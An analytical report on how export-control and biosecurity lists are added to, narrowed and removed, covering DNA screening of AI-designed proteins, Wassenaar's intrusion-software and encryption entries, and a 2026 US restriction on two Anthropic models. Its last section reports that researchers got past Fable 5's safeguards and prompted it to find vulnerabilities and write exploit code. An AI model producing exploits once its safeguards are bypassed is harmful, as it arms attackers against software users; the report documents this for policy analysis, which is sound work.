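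Screening by similarity still works fairly well, even against sequences redesigned with AI. Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening tools whose developers had recently patched them to detect AI-designed versions of hazardous proteins. They gave each tool short DNA fragments encoding such proteins, along with fragments encoding harmless ones. Two tools performed well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed many hazardous fragments and one raised many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

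These results probably overstate how well the screening tools would detect AI-designed proteins in general. The researchers used only proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length, to test whether shorter pieces would be harder to detect. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening tools or synthetic DNA. The team expects screening by similarity to become less effective as design tools improve, and wants developers to work urgently on methods that assess function or consider the customer and the rest of the order.

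### One virus on two lists

Biting midges spread African horse sickness virus, which causes an often fatal disease in horses. The Department of Agriculture removed the virus from the select-agent list on 16 January 2025. It was still the first entry on the Australia Group's list of 27 March 2026.

The two lists can reasonably differ because they have different purposes. The agriculture secretary weighs the threat to animals and plants against the harm to research, while members of the Australia Group want to keep exports from helping a biological weapons programme anywhere. A virus that American vets could contain might do far more damage in a country whose farmers rely on horses and donkeys.

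The two kinds of list also place different burdens on laboratories. The select-agent rules apply for as long as a laboratory keeps the agent, whereas an export control matters only when the laboratory wants to send it abroad. Governments can therefore justify export controls on agents that pose too little risk to justify select-agent registration.

Delay could also explain the difference, since the Australia Group needs a proposal and consensus to remove an entry. But its members revised the list in March 2026, 14 months after the American removal, and took off a different virus. They may have considered African horse sickness virus and kept it, or nobody may have proposed removing it.

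Other entries suggest that delay is only part of the explanation. The export list also includes the four hantaviruses that CDC decided in 2024 not to add to the select-agent list, so for these viruses the Australia Group had no American removal to catch up with.

An American laboratory can therefore keep African horse sickness virus without registering as a select-agent laboratory, but may need an export licence to send it to a colleague abroad. The 2024 screening framework similarly had DNA suppliers use the select-agent list for domestic orders and the Commerce Control List for international ones, so a sequence specific to the virus could be of concern in an order from abroad but not in one from an American customer. The July 2026 research policy uses neither list, so a scientist who wanted federal money to make the virus more transmissible would still have to show that the work did not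 fall under the ban.

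## How entries are narrowed or removed

Few entries on any control list expire automatically. African horse sickness virus, for example, left the US select-agent list because officials proposed its removal and completed a rulemaking. In the export-control regimes, every member must agree to a removal. Governments therefore tend to narrow an entry instead of deleting it. They raise a threshold, exempt certain activities, or relax the licensing rules without changing the entry's text. Two long disputes over software, about hacking tools and encryption, ended this way.

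### Why entries stay

Many proposals to remove an entry begin with companies, and Evans points out that their influence depends partly on whether they can move abroad. A company that can't get a control changed may move its business to a country with looser rules, which can hurt the state more than the sales the control was meant to prevent. University researchers and small firms can rarely threaten to move.

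Officials have less reason to remove an entry. An unnecessary entry costs many exporters a little each, and hardly anyone outside the industry notices. If officials remove an entry and the item later turns up in a weapons programme, people will ask who approved the removal. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were similarly cautious in their 2010 to 2013 review and deleted very little.

The consensus rule protects existing entries. One member can block an addition as easily as a removal, but a government that fails to get an addition can still impose the control on its own exporters. If it fails to get a removal, it is expected to keep the entry, though it can approve licences freely or create a licence exception, a standing permission to export without applying each time.

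### Entries with an expiry date

None of the regimes has a general sunset clause, which would force members to reassess or remove each entry after a set period. Wassenaar sometimes gives a single entry an expiry date by adding a "validity note". According to Evans, members do this when they know they must change a text at once but haven't had time to consider the effects of the new wording. Three notes were active in 2012, covering equipment for intercepting mobile communications, information security that doesn't use cryptography, and one type of semiconductor laser.

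An ordinary entry stays on the list if members deadlock, but an entry with a validity note expires unless they extend it. If an extension needs consensus, as other list changes do, a single member can end the control by refusing.

In practice, members do extend entries that have time limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records a new two-year limit on an amended aerospace entry and an extension to the end of 2020 for an entry on aerospace production equipment. The time limits at least oblige members to look at the text again.

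Applying this to the whole list would be hard. With over 1,000 dual-use entries and a ten-year limit, members would have to settle about 100 renewals a year, roughly the number of proposals they already handle. In 2019 they agreed on only about half of their proposals. Renewals would probably be less contentious than new text, but a member that wanted to make a political point could make important controls expire by objecting.

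### The intrusion-software entry

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in 2010, activists and journalists found that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. Privacy International and other groups pressed Britain to restrict the trade. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the British and French governments then negotiated two new entries for the Wassenaar export-control list, one on "intrusion software" and one on systems for monitoring internet traffic. Members adopted both in December 2013.

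Governments wrote the entry with particular sellers in mind. *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), testimony to Congress by the Commerce official then in charge of export controls, names Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France. Wolf called the entry the regimes' first attempt to control offensive cyber tools.

Software must meet both parts of the definition. First, someone must have designed or modified it "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. Second, it must either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside, which the definition calls "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process".

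Members controlled the systems and software used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software. They also controlled the "technology" (in export-control law, technical information and assistance) for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because doing so could have made ordinary people illegal exporters if their infected computers passed malware on without their knowledge.

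Bratus, Capelis and colleagues argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research … At Risk* (2014) that this two-step structure failed because the underlying definition described ordinary engineering. For example, Microsoft's Detours library, which engineers use to patch, monitor and debug software, intercepts a running program and changes what it does next. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's normal execution path. The definition exempted debuggers and a few other kinds of tool, but security products combine too many techniques for a short list of exemptions to cover.

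The researchers proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which sends data out of a device without informed permission. This definition is closer to what makes surveillance harmful, and it would leave many defensive tools uncontrolled. But a licensing officer cannot tell from the code whether someone gave informed permission, because that depends on the circumstances. The researchers also needed several pages to explain why their definition would not cover online advertising, shopping sites and phone apps.

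### The American proposal of 2015

Every other Wassenaar member had put the 2013 entry into national law by the time the dispute ended, according to a member of the American delegation writing in The Hill. The Commerce Department hesitated because, while drafting its rule, it began to worry that the technology control was much broader than its staff and advisers had understood. In May 2015 it took what Wolf called the "unprecedented step" of publishing a Wassenaar change as a proposal and asking for comments.

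The proposal in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. The bureau confirmed that the entry covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them. It also planned to refuse licences by default for anything that supported "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws the manufacturer has not yet fixed.

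The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the main complaints were that the entries failed to describe the intended items accurately, burdened legitimate transactions with licences, and could cripple security research. Wolf's testimony explains why the first problem was hard to solve. A team testing a client's defences needs tools that avoid detection, defeat protections and run instructions supplied from outside, because a real attacker's software does these things. The client's permission distinguishes the test from an attack, but the definition did not mention permission.

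Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The controls could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations among its own engineers in different countries. They asked for a permanent exception for anyone reporting a flaw to the manufacturer. Google had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but it had also spent more than $4 million on a programme that paid outsiders for such reports, so it knew how often people sent them across borders.

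Some of the trouble came from the American rule, not from Wassenaar. Hinck notes that the Commerce Department had removed exemptions for widely sold software and offered no exception for research. This may help explain why other members adopted the same entry with less public protest. But security companies also objected to the definition itself, and a licence exception in one country could not fix the definition for researchers in another.

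### From removal to exemption

In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States had asked Wassenaar to eliminate the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. She warned that she could not predict the result because all 41 members had to approve (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2016). That December the American negotiators failed to persuade the other members even to narrow the control's wording. They tried again in 2017, with outside security specialists on the delegation, and succeeded.

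The members kept the entry and made three changes to it:

- The control on software and hardware now referred to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text had covered tools that merely operated or communicated with it.
- A note excluded products limited to providing basic software updates.
- Another note excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

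The definition of vulnerability disclosure covers communication with people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017).

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds an unknown flaw in a router made in Germany. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that gets past the router's protections and runs her commands on it. She emails the program to the manufacturer with an explanation of how she built it.

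Her program meets the definition of intrusion software, but intrusion software itself was never controlled. The problem is her explanation, which is technology for developing intrusion software. Under the 2015 proposal, she would probably have needed a licence to send it to Germany, and the bureau might have presumed that it should refuse because nobody had fixed the flaw. The bureau said in published guidance that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not be controlled. Google's lawyers thought it sometimes would be, and a researcher working alone could hardly have settled the question.

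Under the 2017 text she needs no licence. The manufacturer is responsible for fixing the router, so her explanation counts as vulnerability disclosure and falls outside the entry. If she instead built a toolkit for controlling many compromised routers and sold it to security consultants, the disclosure exemption would not apply. Hinck thought it unclear how far the changes protected legitimate tools used for purposes other than disclosure and incident response.

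The United States published its rule in October 2021, nearly four years after the members changed the text. The rule added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the remaining controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception excludes a few of the most heavily restricted countries. It covers only some sales to government customers in a wider range of countries, and only some sales to private customers in countries that raise national-security concerns or are under an American arms embargo. Exporters cannot use it if they know or have reason to know that the customer will break into systems without the owner's authorisation. A company selling a surveillance toolkit to an authoritarian government would therefore usually still need a licence.

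According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, the rule took effect on 7 March 2022. That was more than eight years after Wassenaar adopted the original entry. American researchers were not subject to the control during those years, while researchers in the European Union had worked under the broad version since 2015. Consulting the public delayed the American rule by years but exposed a mistake that the regime's own experts had missed.

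### Encryption leaves the munitions list

Critics compared the 2015 proposal to the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s (Zetter, 2015). Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects both bank payments and military orders. For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, for exporting munitions without a licence. They closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

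The export rules depended largely on key length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. A limit on key length was easy to apply, but it had the same weakness as a limit on computer speed, because attackers could search through longer keys as computers improved.

President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Control List in November 1996, through Executive Order 13026, but exempted it from the usual test of foreign availability. The move was therefore less of a concession than it looked. Officials normally considered commercial interests when controlling goods on that list, and American export law generally required them to drop a licence requirement if foreign suppliers offered goods of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control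 ineffective. Clinton stated in the order that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available, and that the government could not discuss the evidence in public or in court without revealing secrets.

The administration still hoped to keep access to encrypted messages, so it favoured "key recovery", in which a third party would hold a spare key that the authorities could obtain. For a time, it gave better export terms to companies that promised to develop such products.

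| Date | What American companies could export to most countries |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys, after a quick review |
| December 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys, for up to two years, if the company committed to key recovery |
| December 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys, with no such commitment, and stronger products for banks and some other industries |
| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length for private customers, and retail products for governments too, after a one-time review |

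In December 1998, Wassenaar's members also removed encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits from their shared control list, along with mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. They dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products two years later.

### The court challenges

Three Americans challenged the controls as restrictions on free speech. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book on cryptography and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The government allowed the book and refused the disk. A federal judge rejected his claim in 1996.

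Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export licensing system in court. A district judge in California ruled that source code was speech and that the system unlawfully restrained it before publication. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that opinion when it decided to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court held in the law professor Peter Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back to a lower court.

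The courts never forced the government to remove the encryption entry, but they made the old system risky to defend, particularly for source code that anyone could print in a book and export legally. The January 2000 rule let people publish encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government, which addressed much of Bernstein's complaint.

### The evidence on foreign availability

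Companies argued that the controls were costing them sales without denying encryption to anyone. In June 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong algorithms that American companies could not freely export, so foreign customers could buy good encryption from British or German suppliers instead.

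Demonstrations of code-breaking also weakened the case for the key-length limits. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. This showed that an American company limited to 56-bit keys could no longer compete with a company selling stronger encryption, because foreign customers had good reason to refuse products that an attacker with a modest budget could break. It did not prove that stronger products were available abroad.

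The National Security Agency argued that counts of products in foreign catalogues did not show that many people used them. Most users in the 1990s did not encrypt their messages because the products were inconvenient and often incompatible. If American companies built strong encryption into the operating systems and browsers that most of the world used, criminals and foreign governments would be protected by default. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that widespread encryption without key recovery would devastate investigators' ability to fight crime and terrorism.

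The agencies were right to distinguish between supply and use. A control can delay a technology's spread even after determined buyers can get it elsewhere, and, as the agencies predicted, default encryption later reached far more people than specialist products had. But their argument also depended on customers continuing to buy weaker American products while better foreign ones improved, which became less likely the longer the controls lasted.

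Pressure from Congress made it harder for officials to wait. By 1999 more than half the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. That September the administration announced the policy it adopted the following January and proposed $80 million to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence. The product survey, the code-breaking, the court cases and the bill all came within about two years, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

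Encryption stayed on the control list. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security still required companies to register and submit many encryption products for review, though most could then use a licence exception. Wassenaar's members were still amending their encryption entries in 2017.

### Exempting an activity or releasing the item

The intrusion-software dispute ended with an exemption for certain activities. A researcher who sends a manufacturer an explanation of a router's flaw so that it can be repaired is exempt, but she may need a licence to sell the same explanation to a surveillance company. This protects defenders while keeping some control over the trade. It also departs from Wassenaar's usual drafting guidelines, under which members should avoid "subjective controls" that treat an item differently according to its purpose. Evans quotes the guidelines as calling for technical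 characteristics that industry can measure. Members tried to separate attack from defence by technical characteristics in 2013 and failed.

An exemption based on purpose is easier to abuse, because someone selling an attack technique can describe the sale as vulnerability disclosure and a customs officer reading the file will not be able to tell otherwise. The 2017 text therefore includes a note preserving governments' right to check compliance. The bureau said it could ask for information about exempt items but did not intend to create extra paperwork.

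For most ordinary sales of encryption, officials stopped trying to separate acceptable users from dangerous ones. Companies and customers no longer had to prove their purpose, but criminals could buy the products too. Officials could accept this more easily because criminals could already get encryption elsewhere. That argument would have been weaker for the surveillance toolkits of 2013, because the three suppliers Wolf named were all in Wassenaar countries, where governments could still control the sales.

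Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in their study of the intrusion-software debate and its historical parallels, stress how hard it remains to define a cyber weapon rigorously. A foreign-availability test avoids that problem, because an official only has to show that people can obtain the item. Governments sometimes fail to do even this much work, as the Commerce Department's missing market studies for computers showed.

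### Do lists mainly grow?

The history so far might suggest that lists grow easily and rarely shrink. The published counts give a less consistent picture.

The 2017 Wassenaar summary is detailed enough to count additions and deletions. Members made eight additions (seven new entries and one new paragraph in an existing entry) and deleted nine paragraphs that had described controlled items, including entries on mechanical high-speed cameras. Some of these changes only moved text. Members deleted one laser-related paragraph and created an entry for wavefront-measuring equipment elsewhere, with a cross-reference between the two. Excluding that pair leaves seven additions and eight deletions.

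Deletions are also an unreliable guide to whether controls were loosened. Members removed 37 definitions from the general section that year, but they put them back as technical notes beside the entries that used them, so exporters gained nothing. Deleting the performance criteria for submarine diesel engines widened the control. Members also loosened some entries without removing any text. They raised one limit for computers from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops and exempted vulnerability disclosure.

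The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) also records the deletion of two paragraphs on advanced materials. Its *Summary of Changes* (2021) records that members deleted an entry on materials-processing technology and added two explosives. These examples show that Wassenaar regularly removes text, though they are too few to establish a trend.

The Australia Group's chemical list grew much more clearly. It began with five precursors in 1985, alongside a voluntary "warning list" of others. Members made the warning list compulsory in 1991, and a later count found 63 precursors. The group added biological agents and equipment in the early 1990s and has since added more, with only occasional removals. Much of this growth came from covering new subjects rather than failing to remove old ones. A nerve-agent precursor also stays dangerous when better chemicals appear, whereas a fast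 computer becomes ordinary within a few years.

These counts measure how often lists change, but they are weak evidence of how hard each change was. Judging that would require knowing how many proposed removals failed, and Wassenaar does not publish its rejected proposals. The select-agent record is better evidence because the proposals are public. CDC could add an agent to that list within weeks, while removing *Brucella* took nine years.

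A list's length is also a poor measure of how much it controls. During the Cold War, European members of CoCom, the Western export-control committee, often narrowed entries that the United States wanted to keep broad. Evans notes that this tended to make the text longer, because a narrow entry needs more qualifications than a broad one. The 2017 notes on intrusion software also lengthened the list while reducing the number of people who needed a licence.

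CoCom made its largest reductions when its members changed their view of the list's purpose. They cut the list substantially in 1954 and 1958, after the Korean War, then left it largely unchanged for twenty years despite growing disagreement and increasing requests for exceptions. In 1990, as communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, senior officials overrode the normal review process, removed whole categories of technology, and replaced the industrial list with a much shorter one.

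## What covers the gap when a list is out of date

Any list that takes a year or more to change will miss some dangerous items in the meantime. American officials can fill the gap for pathogens with interim rules. Export-control officials have other tools, which differ in how quickly they take effect and whether they expire.

| Tool | Who decides | When it applies | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
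| Catch-all control | The exporter and the licensing authority | When one of them learns of a dangerous use | When the authority rules on the sale |
| Letter to a named company | The US Commerce Department | When the company receives it | When the department withdraws it |
| Temporary "0Y521" entry | The Commerce, Defense and State departments | On publication | After a year, unless officials extend it |
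| Entry under the 2018 emerging-technology law | Several US departments | Usually after public comment | No fixed date |

### Catch-all controls

Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The rule also covers military uses in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

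In Luxembourg and Hungary, a company must also apply for a licence if it "has grounds for suspecting" one of these uses, according to the national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

Suppose a Hungarian company makes pumps that fall just short of the listed specifications for handling corrosive chemicals. A new customer abroad orders twenty, offers cash and turns down the usual installation service. The order gives the company grounds for suspicion, so it must apply for an export licence even though the pumps aren't listed. In a country with only the basic EU rule, the company could ship the pumps without a licence unless it knew of a weapons use or the authorities had warned it.

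The basic rule gives a company little reason to question its customers, because the company is safer not knowing the answers. A suspicion test corrects this but is vaguer, and a small firm may miss a warning sign that an intelligence agency would recognise.

Catch-all controls also apply only when the buyer or use is suspicious, so they work poorly for technologies like quantum computing, where governments worry that a rival country will build a general capability over many years, partly through ordinary laboratories and companies.

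### Letters to a single company

American regulations allow the Bureau of Industry and Security to inform a company that a particular export needs a licence, even if no list entry covers the item. According to Lawfare, these "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the delay of public rulemaking. The bureau has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government does not publish the letters, but broader public restrictions often follow. In August 2022, for example, officials told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the A100 to China, about six weeks before the public rule on AI chips.

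Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments review ordinary licence applications, so a single shipment can get more scrutiny than a letter that stops a company selling a product to a whole country.

A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling and may not know that officials are worried. At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The bureau had added nobody to its public blacklist of foreign buyers since October 2025, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the longest gap since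 2008.

### A temporary entry

In 2012 the Commerce Department created a holding category for items that officials want to control before a regime has agreed on an entry. Its code is 0Y521, where Y stands for a letter from A to E that shows the type of item, such as D for software. The Defense and State departments must agree to each use. Officials must find that the item gives at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control.

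The entry lasts for one year. Officials can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed a matching control to the relevant regime. Any further extension requires a special decision by a senior official. If the entry is not extended, the item leaves the category.

On 6 January 2020 the department used the category for AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images. The rule took effect that day, with public comments to follow, and exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. To match the entry, the software had to do four things:

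- let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface
- adjust the marked examples for scale, colour and rotation
- train a deep neural network on them
- use the network to find the same kind of object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

Some companies had feared a broad control on AI, but this one covered only programs that had all of these functions. A developer could avoid it by leaving out the graphical interface, much as Nvidia later designed chips to stay below the government's thresholds.

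The department extended the entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022 while it sought agreement at Wassenaar. Only two ordinary extensions were available, so after January 2023 the control could continue only by special decision. The one-year measure had lasted three years because the regime was slow to act, but officials had to justify it again each January, which they never have to do with a letter.

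### The law on emerging technologies

Congress tried to deal with the gap more systematically in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the administration to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. They must also let the public comment. The government then proposes the technology to the relevant regime, and if members haven't listed it within three years, officials decide whether to keep the American control.

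In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI, biotechnology, robotics and quantum technology. It then added narrow entries a few at a time rather than compiling a general list. Many of the early entries implemented changes that the multilateral export-control regimes had already agreed. One later entry covers software for designing an advanced type of transistor. A 2020 consultation on foundational technologies produced no separate list either. In 2022 the department stopped classifying technologies as "emerging" or "foundational" because the distinction was hard to draw and had delayed some controls.

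The Act gave officials a duty and a procedure, but they still had to describe each technology precisely enough for an exporter to recognise it. "Artificial intelligence" is a field of research, so it cannot serve as an entry. The Act also allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and American officials used that power in June 2026 to restrict two AI models.

### When one member blocks the list

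These tools were designed to cover the gap until the regimes agreed on an entry. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, agreement at Wassenaar became much harder because Russia was still a member and could block any proposal. The regimes made few list changes in 2024, which the memorandum accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes to "the behaviour of Russia". Russia also vetoed several additions at Wassenaar in 2025, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary by the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI.

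Wassenaar's members adopted the smaller changes of 2025, but Russia's vetoes stopped new controls that Western governments badly wanted, including those on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

In January 2024 American and EU officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea that became known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The consensus rule makes it hard for members to expel one of their own. Governments instead began writing the blocked proposals into national law. Spain did so in 2023, and Britain, France and Canada followed in 2024.

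On 6 September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printing, among other items. It also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. An American company would normally need a licence to send a cooling system for quantum computers to an allied country. If that country has adopted an equivalent control, the Bureau of Industry and Security can add the country to a published table for that item, and the company can then ship without applying. This gives allies a commercial reason to match the American controls, and no country can veto the arrangement.

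### How the EU got round the veto

The EU found this harder because the Commission considered that, except on surveillance technology, it could not adopt EU-wide controls independently of the regimes, whose members are mostly individual states. Those states could still add items to their own national lists. Under the dual-use regulation, one state can also require a licence for items on another's list, and the Commission publishes the lists together so that other states can use them. It issued the latest compilation in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

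More than half of EU member states had gone beyond the common list. The Commission warned of an "incoherent patchwork" and of forum shopping, in which traders move an item to a member state that does not control it and export it from there. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports these concerns from a European Parliament research briefing.

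The Commission may amend the EU list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export-control regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as sufficient grounds to amend the list, even though Wassenaar had not adopted the controls. This reading of its powers is somewhat strained, because a commitment by some members is not a decision of the whole arrangement, and because Cyprus is an EU state but not a Wassenaar member.

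On 8 September 2025 the Commission adopted an update covering quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing circuits, high-temperature coatings, 3D printers and peptide synthesisers (machines that build short chains of amino acids). The European Parliament had two months to object. According to Holland High Tech (2025), the Financial Times described the update as the Commission's first action without international consensus since the 2022 invasion.

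The next update, announced in September 2026, added more chipmaking equipment, including tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium on chips, for cleaning single wafers and for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. It also added certain information-security libraries. The update took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). Britain expected to bring regulations with similar additions into force in early December, according to its trade department's *Notice to exporters 2026/24*.

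Wassenaar's members were due to meet in Vienna in December 2026 and had published no outcome by 5 December.

### The argument over coalition lists

Supporters of these coalitions argue that a government at war should not be able to veto controls on technology its own army wants. President Zelensky said that 549 weapon systems Russia used in one night of attacks in October 2025 contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components. But a longer list can do little alone, because many such parts reach Russia despite existing sanctions and controls, through intermediaries in countries such as China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Better enforcement might stop more of them than new entries would.

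The European Commission also argued for a common policy because member states are more exposed to pressure from large allies when they have no common position. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced lithography machines. The Netherlands had cooperated with Washington on restricting sales to China, but in October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to older ASML machines without waiting for Dutch agreement.

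The main objection is that the lists will diverge and lose legitimacy. An exporter that once checked its product against one internationally agreed entry may now have to compare several versions, each with its own wording and start date. Wassenaar's consensus rule also required some agreement among countries with opposed interests, which made it easier to present the controls as security measures. A smaller group of allies can agree faster, but it can also use security to justify protecting its own industries. According to the Parliament briefing, some legal experts already see the EU's 2025 update as part of a wider economic-security policy. A government outside the coalition might reasonably hesitate to copy such a list.

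So far the damage looks limited. SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle the regimes in 2025, and the coalitions have mostly added controls on top of the common list. The coalitions also built on proposals that specialists had already discussed at Wassenaar. If governments stop taking proposals to Wassenaar because they expect a veto, they will lose that shared technical work, and their lists will probably diverge further.

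### The American letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used a company letter against two AI models. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had got round these safeguards and prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

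An official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national-security threat. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the letter arrived at about 5.30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

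Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

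Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act's provision for interim controls on emerging technology and on a catch-all rule that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of use by a foreign military-intelligence service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the catch-all rule concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

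Lawyers also questioned whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that a user could ask a model enough questions to train a copy, but finds it weak. The regulations do not treat source code as exported merely because a foreign recipient could laboriously reconstruct it from a finished program. Before the letter became public, Lawfare thought the likely legal basis was at least plausible on its face.

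### The evidence for the restriction

Unnamed officials gave most of the government's stated reasons. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does such evaluations. Officials had not consulted other departments through a formal review.

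Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing special. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is essentially an argument from foreign availability. Anthropic had an interest in making it, but outsiders with the details could repeat the test on the other models, and the government published no evidence of its own.

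The test doesn't show that officials were wrong to worry on 12 June. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and only safeguards separated Fable from those abilities. Officials had just learned of one way past the safeguards and could not know whether there were others. That uncertainty would justify a short suspension while they checked, but it is weaker support for an order with no end date and no published conditions for lifting it.

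On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had followed the 2018 Act's requirements for public notice and consultation between departments, and what would lead the department to withdraw the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

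### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, citing "significant progress" in the talks (Fortune, 2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security weaknesses, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but produced more false positives in ordinary programming.

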